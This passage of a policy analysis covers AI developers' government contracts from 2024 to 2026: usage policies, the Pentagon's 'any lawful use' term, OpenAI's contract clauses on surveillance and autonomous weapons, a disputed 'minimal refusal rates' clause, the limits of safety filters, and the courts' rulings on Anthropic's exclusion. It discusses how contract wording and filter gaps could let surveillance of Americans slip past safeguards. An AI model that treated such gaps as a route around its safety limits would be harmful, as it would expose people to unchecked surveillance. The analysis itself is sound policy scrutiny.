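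The announcement did not mention the companies' usage policies. Anthropic had written narrow exceptions for chosen agencies and xAI had opened its products to all agencies, but both received the same contract ceiling. At that stage, apparently no developer had lost its place because of a stricter policy. The Pentagon was also offering generative AI models through its own data platforms, including Maven Smart System, which grew out of the project that Google left in 2018. When a unit uses a model through such a platform, the developer may have no direct dealings with that unit.

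OpenAI charged civilian agencies $1 a year for ChatGPT, and xAI charged less, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies*. Anthropic, Google and Meta had government-wide deals too. These deals make it easy for an agency to start using a model but give the developer little opportunity to assess each agency first.

The first public dispute was over policing. Anthropic's June 2024 policy banned all official law-enforcement uses except searches for missing persons and back-office work such as training and summarising documents. In 2025 the news site Semafor reported that the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement felt constrained by the company's rules. One administration official complained that the policy made a moral judgment about how these agencies work, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good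 AI Company in Trump’s America*.

The official had a point, since Congress and the courts are supposed to set limits for the FBI. But Anthropic's published rules were the same for every police force and were not based on an assessment of the FBI. If the company had assessed agencies as well as uses, it could have allowed more to a force that needs warrants and answers to an inspector general than to one without those checks. That would have been fairer to well-supervised forces, but it would probably also have caused worse quarrels, because an agency will resent failing an assessment more than following a rule that applies to everyone.

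Gizmodo notes that OpenAI's policy prohibited the "unauthorized monitoring of individuals". The word "unauthorized" may leave agencies free to do any monitoring that the law authorises, so the customer's own law would set the limit, as it does under the cloud providers' bans on violating legal rights.

### Supply abroad and the meaning of "democratic"

OpenAI for Countries is OpenAI's programme for supplying AI and infrastructure to foreign governments. In the programme's security document, OpenAI offers support to countries that want to build on "democratic AI rails" instead of authoritarian versions that would "consolidate power". The safeguards include controls on staff access, protection against theft of the models, and a risk evaluation before each new model is deployed. OpenAI also works with US export-control officials, and partner countries commit to investing in its American data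 centres.

These measures protect the model from the partner country's spies and criminals but do nothing to protect the country's people from their own government. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the programme's first partner would be the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies. Since that government is not democratic, the programme's use of "democratic" must mean something closer to "American-built".

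Other developers referred to democracy differently. In its announcement, Google described democracies as the countries that should win the technological race. Clegg wrote of the democratic values that the United States upholds, which made Meta's own government the standard. In early 2026 Anthropic called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values". This version is the most useful for due diligence because it identifies something a democracy might do but should not.

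In 2024 and 2025, none of these companies published a test of whether a customer was democratic, such as an index, a minimum score or an outside review. NSO Group's country score was a poor guide to abuse, but anyone could look up a country's ratings and question a sale there. When a developer says only that it supports democracies, outsiders can't tell whether it has broken its own rule.

Developers have firm rules about ownership and location. Anthropic supplies only countries on a published list, and in September 2025 it also barred companies more than half owned by firms from unsupported places such as China, wherever they operate. The xAI agreement excludes any part of a government under a US embargo. A compliance officer can apply such rules by checking a list or a share register. The rules would not stop a sale to an interior ministry unless its whole country was unsupported or under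 embargo.

A ministry that an American developer turns away can also get a model from another developer. Mistral, a French company, publishes many of its models for anyone to download, as Meta does. The ministry could run one on its own servers without telling Mistral what it was for. European governments have a legitimate reason to like this arrangement, because it makes them less dependent on the United States, but it gives the supplier very little chance to assess them.

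### The policies in late 2026

OpenAI has changed its approach the most. In July 2026 it published new principles for its police and national security work, which apply to its existing Pentagon contract and to future deals. The company consulted staff and brought in David Kris, a national security expert, to help run the process, according to *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026).

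The principles come much closer to governance due diligence than the 2024 values did. OpenAI now says being an American ally "is not enough on its own", and that some important allies may not fit a democracy-based framework. It will also consider democratic governance, individual rights, meaningful oversight, and the strength of the applicable laws and accountability bodies. It says it should not deploy powerful systems "where no appropriate actor can meaningfully oversee their use", and that risky deployments may need audit logs. If a partner's conduct persistently conflicts with the principles, OpenAI may narrow, suspend or end the partnership.

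But the principles set no minimum standard for any of these factors and do not specify who applies them. They give the United States a "distinctive role" as OpenAI's home country, and the company expects to work with it. They also leave decisions about force and privacy to governments that are accountable to their publics and act within the rule of law. That reasonably answers people who object to companies overruling elected governments. It also makes the initial assessment of a government much more important, because OpenAI will defer to the governments that pass.

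The ban on mass domestic surveillance also has gaps. It covers only "unauthorized or unconstrained" monitoring of people within a government's own jurisdiction. If a government asked OpenAI to analyse a collection like Unit 8200's recordings of Palestinians, the company would first have to decide whether the people recorded were within that government's jurisdiction. A legislature could also take a very large programme outside the ban by authorising it and putting a few constraints on it.

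By July OpenAI had cyber-defence partnerships with Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, France, Germany, Poland, the Netherlands and EU institutions. Polish prosecutors are still investigating the earlier Pegasus surveillance, but Poland has since changed its government, and defending networks is less dangerous than searching phones, so its inclusion doesn't show that the assessment was lax. OpenAI has not explained how it weighed such facts for any of these countries.

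In August, OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) offered public oversight bodies $5 million in training, technical support and credits. The company also plans to pilot tools that let authorised reviewers examine the inputs and outputs behind a government decision. Only the institutions, not OpenAI, will control the findings. This is a sensible way to build audit capacity without giving a company access to secret files. But the sum is small, a fortieth of the ceiling on one of the 2025 Pentagon awards.

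Anthropic's current usage policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas. Its rules on policing now list prohibited uses, including decisions to investigate, arrest or prosecute, instead of imposing a general ban with exceptions. Police may use Claude for legal research and analysis if the work doesn't serve a prohibited purpose.

xAI now calls itself SpaceXSI. The policy that SpaceXSI (2026) brought into force on 14 August added a ban on high-stakes automated decisions that affect people's safety or legal rights. It still has no clause for governments and still prohibits espionage, which is an odd rule for a company that sells to national security agencies. Either the ban covers only illegal spying, or the agencies' contracts override it. Google's principles still guide its research, products and business decisions, according to Digital Watch's *Google outlines progress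 in responsible AI development*.

OpenAI expects its decisions on particular partnerships to build up into something like "case law", which could eventually make its broad criteria more definite. Unlike courts, which publish their judgments, OpenAI promises to share its precedents only internally. A ministry that OpenAI turned down would have no way to find out whether the company had accepted a similar ministry.

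## The Pentagon contracts of 2026 and the "any lawful use" term

In 2024 and 2025, each AI developer decided what its government customers could do with its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to end this at the Pentagon in an AI strategy memo dated 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days to put standard "any lawful use" language into all of the department's contracts for AI services.

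Suppose a developer's usage policy forbids tracking people through their phones' location data, but the law lets an agency buy that data without a warrant. An "any lawful use" term would allow an analyst at the agency to use the model to track people with that data.

The Pentagon has respectable reasons for wanting the "any lawful use" term. An officer planning an operation can't easily remember which of four models may help with which task, and a supplier that objected halfway through could leave troops without a tool they rely on. Congress, which writes the law, is also elected, unlike the people who write usage policies. But the blogger thezvi, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, calls the wording highly unusual and says defence contracts commonly restrict how the government may use a product.

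Most of the memo is about speed. Hegseth wanted new models in use within 30 days of their public release, and AI tools available to three million military and civilian staff. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive any requirement that isn't in a statute, and the memo lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate. A supplier should pay attention to these orders too, because an agency's internal rules often restrain it more day to day than statutes do.

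### Where the rules stand

The 180 days ended on 8 July. There seems to be no public confirmation that the under secretary met the deadline, but by then OpenAI, Google and xAI had signed new agreements for classified networks. The deadline probably mattered more to smaller contractors.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for civilian agencies, proposed a clause with a similar term in March. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) instructed contracting officers to include the clause in contracts for AI capabilities. According to the law firm Baker Botts, suppliers would have granted an irrevocable licence to use their systems "for any lawful Government purpose", and the clause would have overridden conflicting commercial terms. Tillipman notes that the draft would also have stopped systems from refusing requests because of a supplier's "discretionary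 policies".

Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have had to vouch for the AI developer behind its product, although it had accepted that developer's terms by clicking a box and could not negotiate them.

Industry objected, and on 17 June GSA published a much narrower version. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the government's licence would now cover only the purposes and work described in the contract. An agency would therefore have to write down what it wants the model for, which gives a supplier stated purposes to assess. The clause was still a proposal in July, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). GSA took comments until 3 August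 and does not appear to have adopted a final version since.

Congress could settle some of these questions in its annual defence bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June. The draft would require military AI systems to have a way for people to intervene or shut them down, and to have records of the data and logic behind each choice of target, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Pentagon would also have to keep a central record of failures and near misses. The draft is less specific about domestic surveillance than several rival bills from Democratic senators.

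An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee would bar the Pentagon from spending money on AI for domestic surveillance that requires a warrant. The ban would miss a good deal of surveillance, because the Pentagon holds that it needs no warrant for data it buys. Another proposal would help outsiders more directly. According to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026), one chamber's draft would make the Pentagon publicly report "other transaction" agreements, which most of the AI deals appear to be, in the same way as ordinary contracts.

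None of these provisions had become law by late October. The House passed its bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, a week after Democrats had blocked the Senate's version. Lee (2026) reports in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that the Democrats objected mainly to the war in Iran, so the votes are weak evidence of support for or opposition to AI rules. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House bill with a Senate text that only a committee had approved so far. A week later, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to add limits to the final bill.

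### The published OpenAI language

OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks on 27 February, after a few days of negotiation and hours after Hegseth had moved to blacklist Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later called the deal "rushed". The company published two paragraphs of the contract on 28 February. On 2 March it published two more sentences, which it and the Pentagon had added after public criticism. It has not published the rest of the contract.

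The first paragraph lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes" and then sets two limits. The system may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. It also may not take over high-stakes decisions that require human approval under the same rules. Both limits apply only where another rule already requires a human to be involved.

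The main rule on weapons is the Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Arms Control Association points out that this phrase has lacked a clear definition.

OpenAI's stated red lines are broader than the contract's text. One red line forbids using its technology for high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" systems, but the contract forbids such a decision only if existing rules require a human to make it. A supplier's staff and customers could easily remember the red line and forget this condition.

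The second paragraph, on intelligence work, requires the department to handle private information in line with the Fourth Amendment, two statutes and Executive Order 12333, among other rules, and forbids "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. The executive order is an odd safeguard because it allows agencies to collect communications abroad, including Americans' communications that they pick up incidentally, as the journalist Mike Masnick observed in comments reported by Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*.

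OpenAI says the contract fixes these rules as they stood at signing. The published text best supports this claim for the weapons directive, which it cites by the date of a particular version, 25 January 2023. It cites the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) only by name and original year, 1978, although Congress has amended the act many times, and it gives no date for the executive order. An unpublished clause may fix the versions of those two. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Nolan that nothing OpenAI had released would stop the department from changing its policies later.

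### "Intentionally" and "consistent with applicable laws"

Under the first sentence added on 2 March, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws". The qualifiers "intentionally" and "consistent with applicable laws" may weaken the ban considerably.

An analyst might ask the model to map a foreign arms dealer's contacts from a million intercepted messages, and the answer might include 300 Americans, with their travel plans and money troubles. Because nobody set out to watch Americans, the department could say that it had not intentionally used the system for domestic surveillance. Tillipman argues that the word "intentionally" may "swallow the prohibition" unless the contract defines domestic surveillance to include such foreseeable results or sets rules for handling them.

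Intelligence officials have relied on similar words before. In 2013 a senator asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the National Security Agency (NSA) collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, then added "Not wittingly". Documents that Edward Snowden leaked a few months later showed that the agency routinely did. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* describes this exchange and quotes a former Pentagon official who calls the word "intentional" a "get out of jail free card".

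The phrase "consistent with applicable laws" has two possible readings. It could mean that the law forbids such surveillance too, which would reinforce the ban. Or it could limit the ban to surveillance that the law already forbids, in which case the sentence adds almost nothing to a contract for lawful purposes. Tillipman finds the wording unclear but leans towards the second reading, because the rest of the published text also defines its limits by reference to laws that the Pentagon interprets.

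In the second added sentence, which is stronger, the department "understands" the ban to cover deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. US law largely allows such purchases. In 2021 the New York Times reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency had bought Americans' location data without a warrant, with its lawyers' approval. Katrina Mulligan, an OpenAI executive, was wrong about the Pentagon's own view of the law when she wrote that the Pentagon had "no legal authority" to collect or analyse commercial data at scale.

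Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, thinks this sentence would go beyond current law if the department applied it in good faith. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds. In comments quoted by thezvi, he plays an "evil" Pentagon lawyer looking for a way around the sentence. The lawyer first argues that "surveillance" has a narrow meaning in FISA that covers intercepting communications but not analysing bought data. He then argues that "tracking" and "monitoring" both imply watching someone over time, so a single question about who in Tulsa visited a mosque and then booked a trip to New York would be neither.

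The first argument looks weak because the sentence expressly mentions bought data, and the lawyer would have to explain why those words are there. The second is more worrying because a model can assemble a detailed picture of someone's life in one answer, so an analyst may no longer need to watch that person for weeks.

### OpenAI's other protections

OpenAI also says the department confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, will not use the service without a new agreement. Carson told The Intercept that he doubted this was in the contract, because it would keep the model out of intelligence analysis in the middle of a war. OpenAI has not published a contract clause that contains this restriction.

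OpenAI argues that its cloud-only deployment rules out fully autonomous weapons, since those would need a model on the weapon itself. A drone that has lost its connection would need one, but a drone with a working data link could presumably take instructions from a model in a data centre. thezvi reports that Anthropic thought the distinction between cloud and onboard models made little difference.

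OpenAI's strongest claim is that it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, with cleared staff "in the loop". Government records partly support this. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes a 27 February contract amendment that allows OpenAI engineers to work in places such as combatant commands to help government employees set up and use the system. Another section, headed "System Oversight", may cover monitoring, but the government redacted it entirely.

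### Google, xAI and Anthropic

Google agreed terms with the Pentagon for classified work in April. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* traces the phrase "any lawful government purpose" to one anonymous source who spoke to The Information. More than 560 Google employees had published a letter the day before, asking the company to refuse such a deal. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* later confirmed through its own source that the agreement allows "all lawful use". It also repeated The Information's report that Google will adjust its safety settings at the government's request.

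A Google spokesperson said the company remains committed to a "consensus" against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. That commitment does not by itself give Google a right to stop such uses. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, complained publicly that Google "can't veto usage" and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

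The table shows the kind of evidence for each company's terms. For Anthropic, it lists the terms the company sought but did not get.

| Company | Permitted uses | Limits | Control of the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes (contract text) | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans; no independent direction of autonomous weapons where rules require human control (contract text) | Full discretion over the safety stack (company statement) |
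| Google | Any lawful government purpose (press reports, anonymous sources) | Commitment to a consensus against two uses (company statement) | Google adjusts settings on request (press report) |
| xAI | Classified military work (press report) | None apparent (press report) | Not public |
| Anthropic, as sought | Uses outside its two bans (company statement) | Explicit bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons (company statement) | The company could enforce the bans itself (press report) |

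Accounts of Anthropic's earlier contract differ. The company says its Pentagon contracts never included mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons as uses, while thezvi says they expressly prohibited both. An express prohibition is stronger, because a customer can argue that a use the contract merely omits is allowed.

The blogger also gives the fullest account of why the talks failed. The Pentagon wanted to promise human oversight and the ability to override the system "as appropriate", and Anthropic's lawyers thought those two words would let the Pentagon drop the promise whenever it chose. Late in the talks, the Pentagon reportedly gave up most uses of the phrase. It still insisted on using Claude to analyse large amounts of public and third-party data on Americans, and Anthropic refused.

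This account draws partly on private sources and needs some caution. For example, the federal court's later findings contradict its claim that Claude Gov had filters that could refuse requests. If the account of the talks is right, the Pentagon signed an agreement with OpenAI that included a sentence about bought data within days of refusing Anthropic something similar. The Pentagon may have preferred a limit that it would interpret itself, or its relations with Anthropic may have become too bad for a deal.

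### The contract papers and "minimal refusal rates"

In September 2026 The Intercept reported on more than 400 pages of contract papers it obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. The papers cover the July 2025 awards to the four companies and later amendments. They include OpenAI's agreement for classified networks but not yet the matching ones for Google and xAI. The Intercept notes that the Google and xAI papers have no section on system oversight, but the later agreements, which the government has not yet released, may contain one.

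All four companies signed terms under which they would brief the Pentagon on their models and forecast the risks of future models. Heidy Khlaaf, now at the AI Now Institute, objects that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess the dangers of their own products. The Pentagon, in turn, could give the companies test data and "appropriate briefings" on its missions, threats and plans for AI.

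A developer could learn a lot about its customer from such briefings. But the contracts presented them as a way to improve the technology, and they did not keep the companies informed about how it was used. When Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used the company's tools in an American air strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he did not know.

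The most disputed document is a version of OpenAI's contract, numbered P00003, that deals with refusals. Under it, the company was to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* also describes a document that OpenAI and the government signed on 6 February, which indicates that the company agreed that day to an expanded version of P00003.

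OpenAI says it "has never agreed" to such wording. By its account, the Pentagon proposed the clause in an early draft, OpenAI rejected it, and the Pentagon removed it.

The government's account changed several times. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, and hours later withdrew the confirmation. A Pentagon official suggested that there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing", promised a full explanation and then stopped replying. Days later the lawyer said that the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, with no date. (The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, a dispute that its articles disclose.)

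OpenAI denies ever accepting the phrase, while the Pentagon's spokesperson said only that it does not appear in any "active" contract, which would be true even if a signed version had once contained it. The 27 February agreement has the same heading about testing and refining Mission Models, but the government blacked out the text below it. Outsiders can't settle the question until the department produces the document it says is correct.

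By OpenAI's own account, the Pentagon asked for a model that seldom refuses. The request may be innocent, since the public version of ChatGPT declines to help rank targets for drone strikes and an air force would have no use for a model that does that. Khlaaf thinks the request probably means "little or no safeguards", which is possible, but a developer could also reduce refusals by removing only those that make no sense for soldiers. The request matters mainly because refusals are part of the safety stack, which OpenAI presents as its best protection.

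### Late remedies and technical control

Tillipman's main objection is that the government interprets the law first and the supplier's remedy comes too late. Suppose the Pentagon's lawyers approve a search of purchased data that OpenAI thinks the contract forbids. OpenAI can complain and, if the department disagrees, pursue whatever dispute process the contract provides. But a decision may take months or years, and analysts will have finished the search long before then.

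Ending the contract would also withdraw the model from everyone using it properly, and it would not undo the search. Ending it might not be possible, either. The Washington Post reported that military commanders depended so heavily on Claude that, if Anthropic told the military to stop using it, the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready.

OpenAI responds that its safety stack enforces the limits, so OpenAI doesn't need to win a lawsuit if the system blocks the request. Tillipman accepts that this may be OpenAI's most meaningful protection, because it could work before the harm occurs.

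But it is unclear whether OpenAI may block a request that the government considers lawful. In his memo, Hegseth asks for models without constraints on lawful military uses, and Tillipman reads this as covering technical refusals as well as contract terms. According to thezvi, both sides in the Anthropic talks cared so much about the wording because they believed that an "all lawful use" contract would make it unlawful to design a safety stack that refuses lawful and otherwise safe requests. thezvi does not vouch for that legal theory. If the theory is right, the sentences added on 2 March matter more than they appear to, because they give OpenAI a contractual reason to block at least some surveillance.

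Filters also lack access to most of the facts that make a use lawful. An analyst might upload a file and ask which of 4,000 phones spent the night near a particular address. The request would look the same whether the analyst was hunting a kidnapper with a warrant, watching a foreign naval base, or listing the people who slept at a protest camp in Ohio. A filter can reliably catch a visibly forbidden use, such as an order to fire without human approval, but it is much less useful when lawfulness depends on where the data came from or what a judge has authorized.

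Altman told OpenAI staff that they "do not get to make operational decisions". He hoped that good models would keep the government willing to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them", and he expected at least one rival, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted. On that view, OpenAI can keep its safety stack only while its models are good enough for the government to put up with it.

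### What a supplier needs to find out before accepting the term

A supplier that keeps its own red lines needs to know fairly little about its customer's law. If it forbids using its tool to search journalists' phones, our interior ministry may not do so, even if the country's courts would allow it. But a supplier that accepts an "any lawful use" term has to know whether the law protects journalists, whether there is an exception for national security, and how often officials use that exception. If the country has no law on the subject, the term lets the ministry use the tool to search any journalist's phone.

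The same words therefore give different governments very different permissions. A supplier could sign identical contracts with two ministries, one of which needs a judge's approval for each search while the other needs only a minister's signature.

It also matters who can change each limit in OpenAI's contract. The Fourth Amendment is very hard to change, and Congress would have to amend FISA. But a president can replace an executive order without Congress, and the department can rewrite its own directive on autonomous weapons. Even if the contract fixes the older versions, the supplier would be asking an agency to follow a rule that its own leaders had abandoned.

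The supplier also needs to know how the agency's lawyers interpret the law, because their interpretation will normally govern until someone overturns it. The Defense Intelligence Agency's purchase of location data shows how much that interpretation can differ from what the public, or even an executive at a supplier, thinks the law says. Agencies often keep this legal advice secret, but a supplier can at least ask for the agency's written position on the uses that worry it most, and treat a refusal to answer as a finding.

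It also matters who could correct a bad reading, and how soon. An inspector general who can see classified files may do more to correct one than a court that never hears of the case. The former Pentagon official who spoke to The Intercept doubted that a one-star general could report serious misuse without the defence secretary moving them to another post.

The supplier has to make these inquiries before it signs, because an "any lawful use" term gives it no right to object if it later learns that the law permits something appalling. With a usage policy, it could respond to a worrying discovery by enforcing its own rule.

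## What refusing and supplying have cost companies (2026)

Four developers won Pentagon awards in July 2025, and only Anthropic refused the "any lawful use" term. The dispute began that autumn during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform, when the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. From December, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft wording. The US District Court for the Northern District of California later described these private talks as consistently respectful.

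### From ultimatum to blacklist

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would exclude its products from government systems on security grounds, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act. These threats are hard to reconcile, since a company that endangers national security would not also be essential to it.

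Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give it the access it wanted. He had repeatedly offered in the private emails to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the US military could have "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would bar a caterer that supplied an army base from using Claude for its accounts.

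The paperwork came afterwards, with a four-page memo from Michael on the next business day and a formal determination that Hegseth signed on 3 March. Anthropic learned of the determination on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed the company about the latest draft contract and said "we are very close here". Anthropic did not see the determination itself until 19 March, ten days after it sued, according to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026).

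Civilian agencies had already begun to comply. The Treasury, the State Department and the federal personnel office cut off Claude, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use it. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. One partner switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the US District Court for the Northern District of California that, if all the measures stood, it would lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and several billion dollars of its 2026 revenue overall.

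That was the company's forecast, and the full measures lasted less than a month. On 26 March the San Francisco court temporarily blocked them. AM 590 The Answer's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* reports that the government then removed the labels at issue in that case and took steps to let its employees and contractors use Claude. But Hegseth had made a second designation under another statute, and on 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend it. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military supply during a war, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. MeriTalk reports that contractors still could not use Claude on defence contracts.

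The government did not act as though it feared sabotage. In April, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model with strong cybersecurity skills. According to news reports cited by the San Francisco court, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using the model.

### Two statutes and two rulings

Both statutes let the government exclude a technology supplier without the usual procedures for barring a contractor. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* found no earlier public designation under section 3252 and only one under the 2018 act that contains section 4713. That designation applied to Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with Russian ties, and was limited to intelligence contracts.

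| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate a product |
| What the government can exclude | The supplier's products from the Pentagon's national security systems | The supplier from an agency's contracts, and from subcontracts for that agency's work |
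| Main procedural safeguard | Telling Congress which milder measures officials considered | Giving the supplier notice and a chance to respond first, unless the need is urgent |
| Result for Anthropic | San Francisco court struck it down, 27 August | Washington appeals court upheld it 2–1, 25 September |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled that section 3252 targets covert acts, and that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that the Pentagon had broken its own procedures. Hegseth wrote that milder measures were unavailable, but nothing showed that anyone had considered any. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the one on file came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth's order against all commercial activity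 with Anthropic.

Lin's finding of retaliation rested largely on the government's statements. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The Pentagon had accepted stricter usage limits for two years, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that it had worried about supply chain risk until the dispute became public. Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising them, and had denied it a hearing beforehand. But she left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully and choose another vendor.

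In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals dealt only with the section 4713 designation. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a risk covered by the statute. They reasoned that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform as needed.

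The majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy but did not accept that the advocacy caused the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints this part of the opinion. Katsas noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding and had still won a Pentagon award in 2025. Officials acted only after the company refused the contract term. The majority also held that prompt notice, followed by a fair chance to contest the exclusion, satisfied due process.

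Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, concluding that the statute did not authorise the exclusion, so she had no need to decide the free-speech claim. At the hearing in May, she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*). Two of the four judges who ruled on the designations therefore thought that Hegseth had exceeded his statutory powers, though under different statutes.

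The wording explains part of the split, since "any person" is much broader than "an adversary". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's statements point to different threats. But the judges also drew different conclusions from similar facts. In San Francisco, the government repeatedly cited prompts that Claude had refused at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. Lin replied that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The overseas operation also came up in the San Francisco case. An Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in it, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

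Timing can't show why the Pentagon acted, because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both a public criticism and a final refusal. Michael's "very close" email is better evidence. It is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage, but would make sense if officials were using the designation to press for a contract term. That would support Katsas on the Pentagon's motive and Lin on whether the security risk was real.

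On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also complained that an American company had received less procedural protection than suspected foreign terrorist organisations. The petition was still undecided on 20 November, and the exclusion remains valid unless the court overturns it. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are a weak basis for a forecast.

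Other suppliers have reason to worry in the meantime. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the trade group CCIA, warns that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. The majority treated restrictions built into a model as evidence of risk. Officials could cite the ruling against OpenAI if its safety stack blocked a request they considered lawful.

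### What supplying can cost

Lawsuits over supply have so far cost companies much less. In *Al Shimari v. CACI*, three Iraqis sued an American contractor that had provided interrogators at Abu Ghraib, the prison in Iraq where US personnel abused detainees in 2003 and 2004. They sued under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in American courts over a small class of grave violations of international law, including torture. A jury in Virginia awarded them $42 million in November 2024, and an appeals court affirmed the verdict in 2026.

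The verdict shows that working for the US military does not by itself protect a contractor from liability. CACI had argued that the army controlled the interrogators CACI supplied. An AI developer could make that argument more convincingly about a model on an air-gapped network, because it has no staff there and cannot see the prompts. Its position would be closer to CACI's if it sent engineers to work inside a military command, as OpenAI's contract allows. Even so, helping a command set up software is very different from conspiring to abuse prisoners, which is what CACI was accused of.

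The allegations against Cisco involve work closer to what an AI developer does. Members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, say the company designed and customised surveillance technology that helped Chinese security services find them, and that it knew they would face torture. Cisco denies wrongdoing. In 2023 a federal appeals court let claims of aiding and abetting proceed. The Supreme Court then agreed to decide whether the Alien Tort Statute and a separate law on torture allow such claims.

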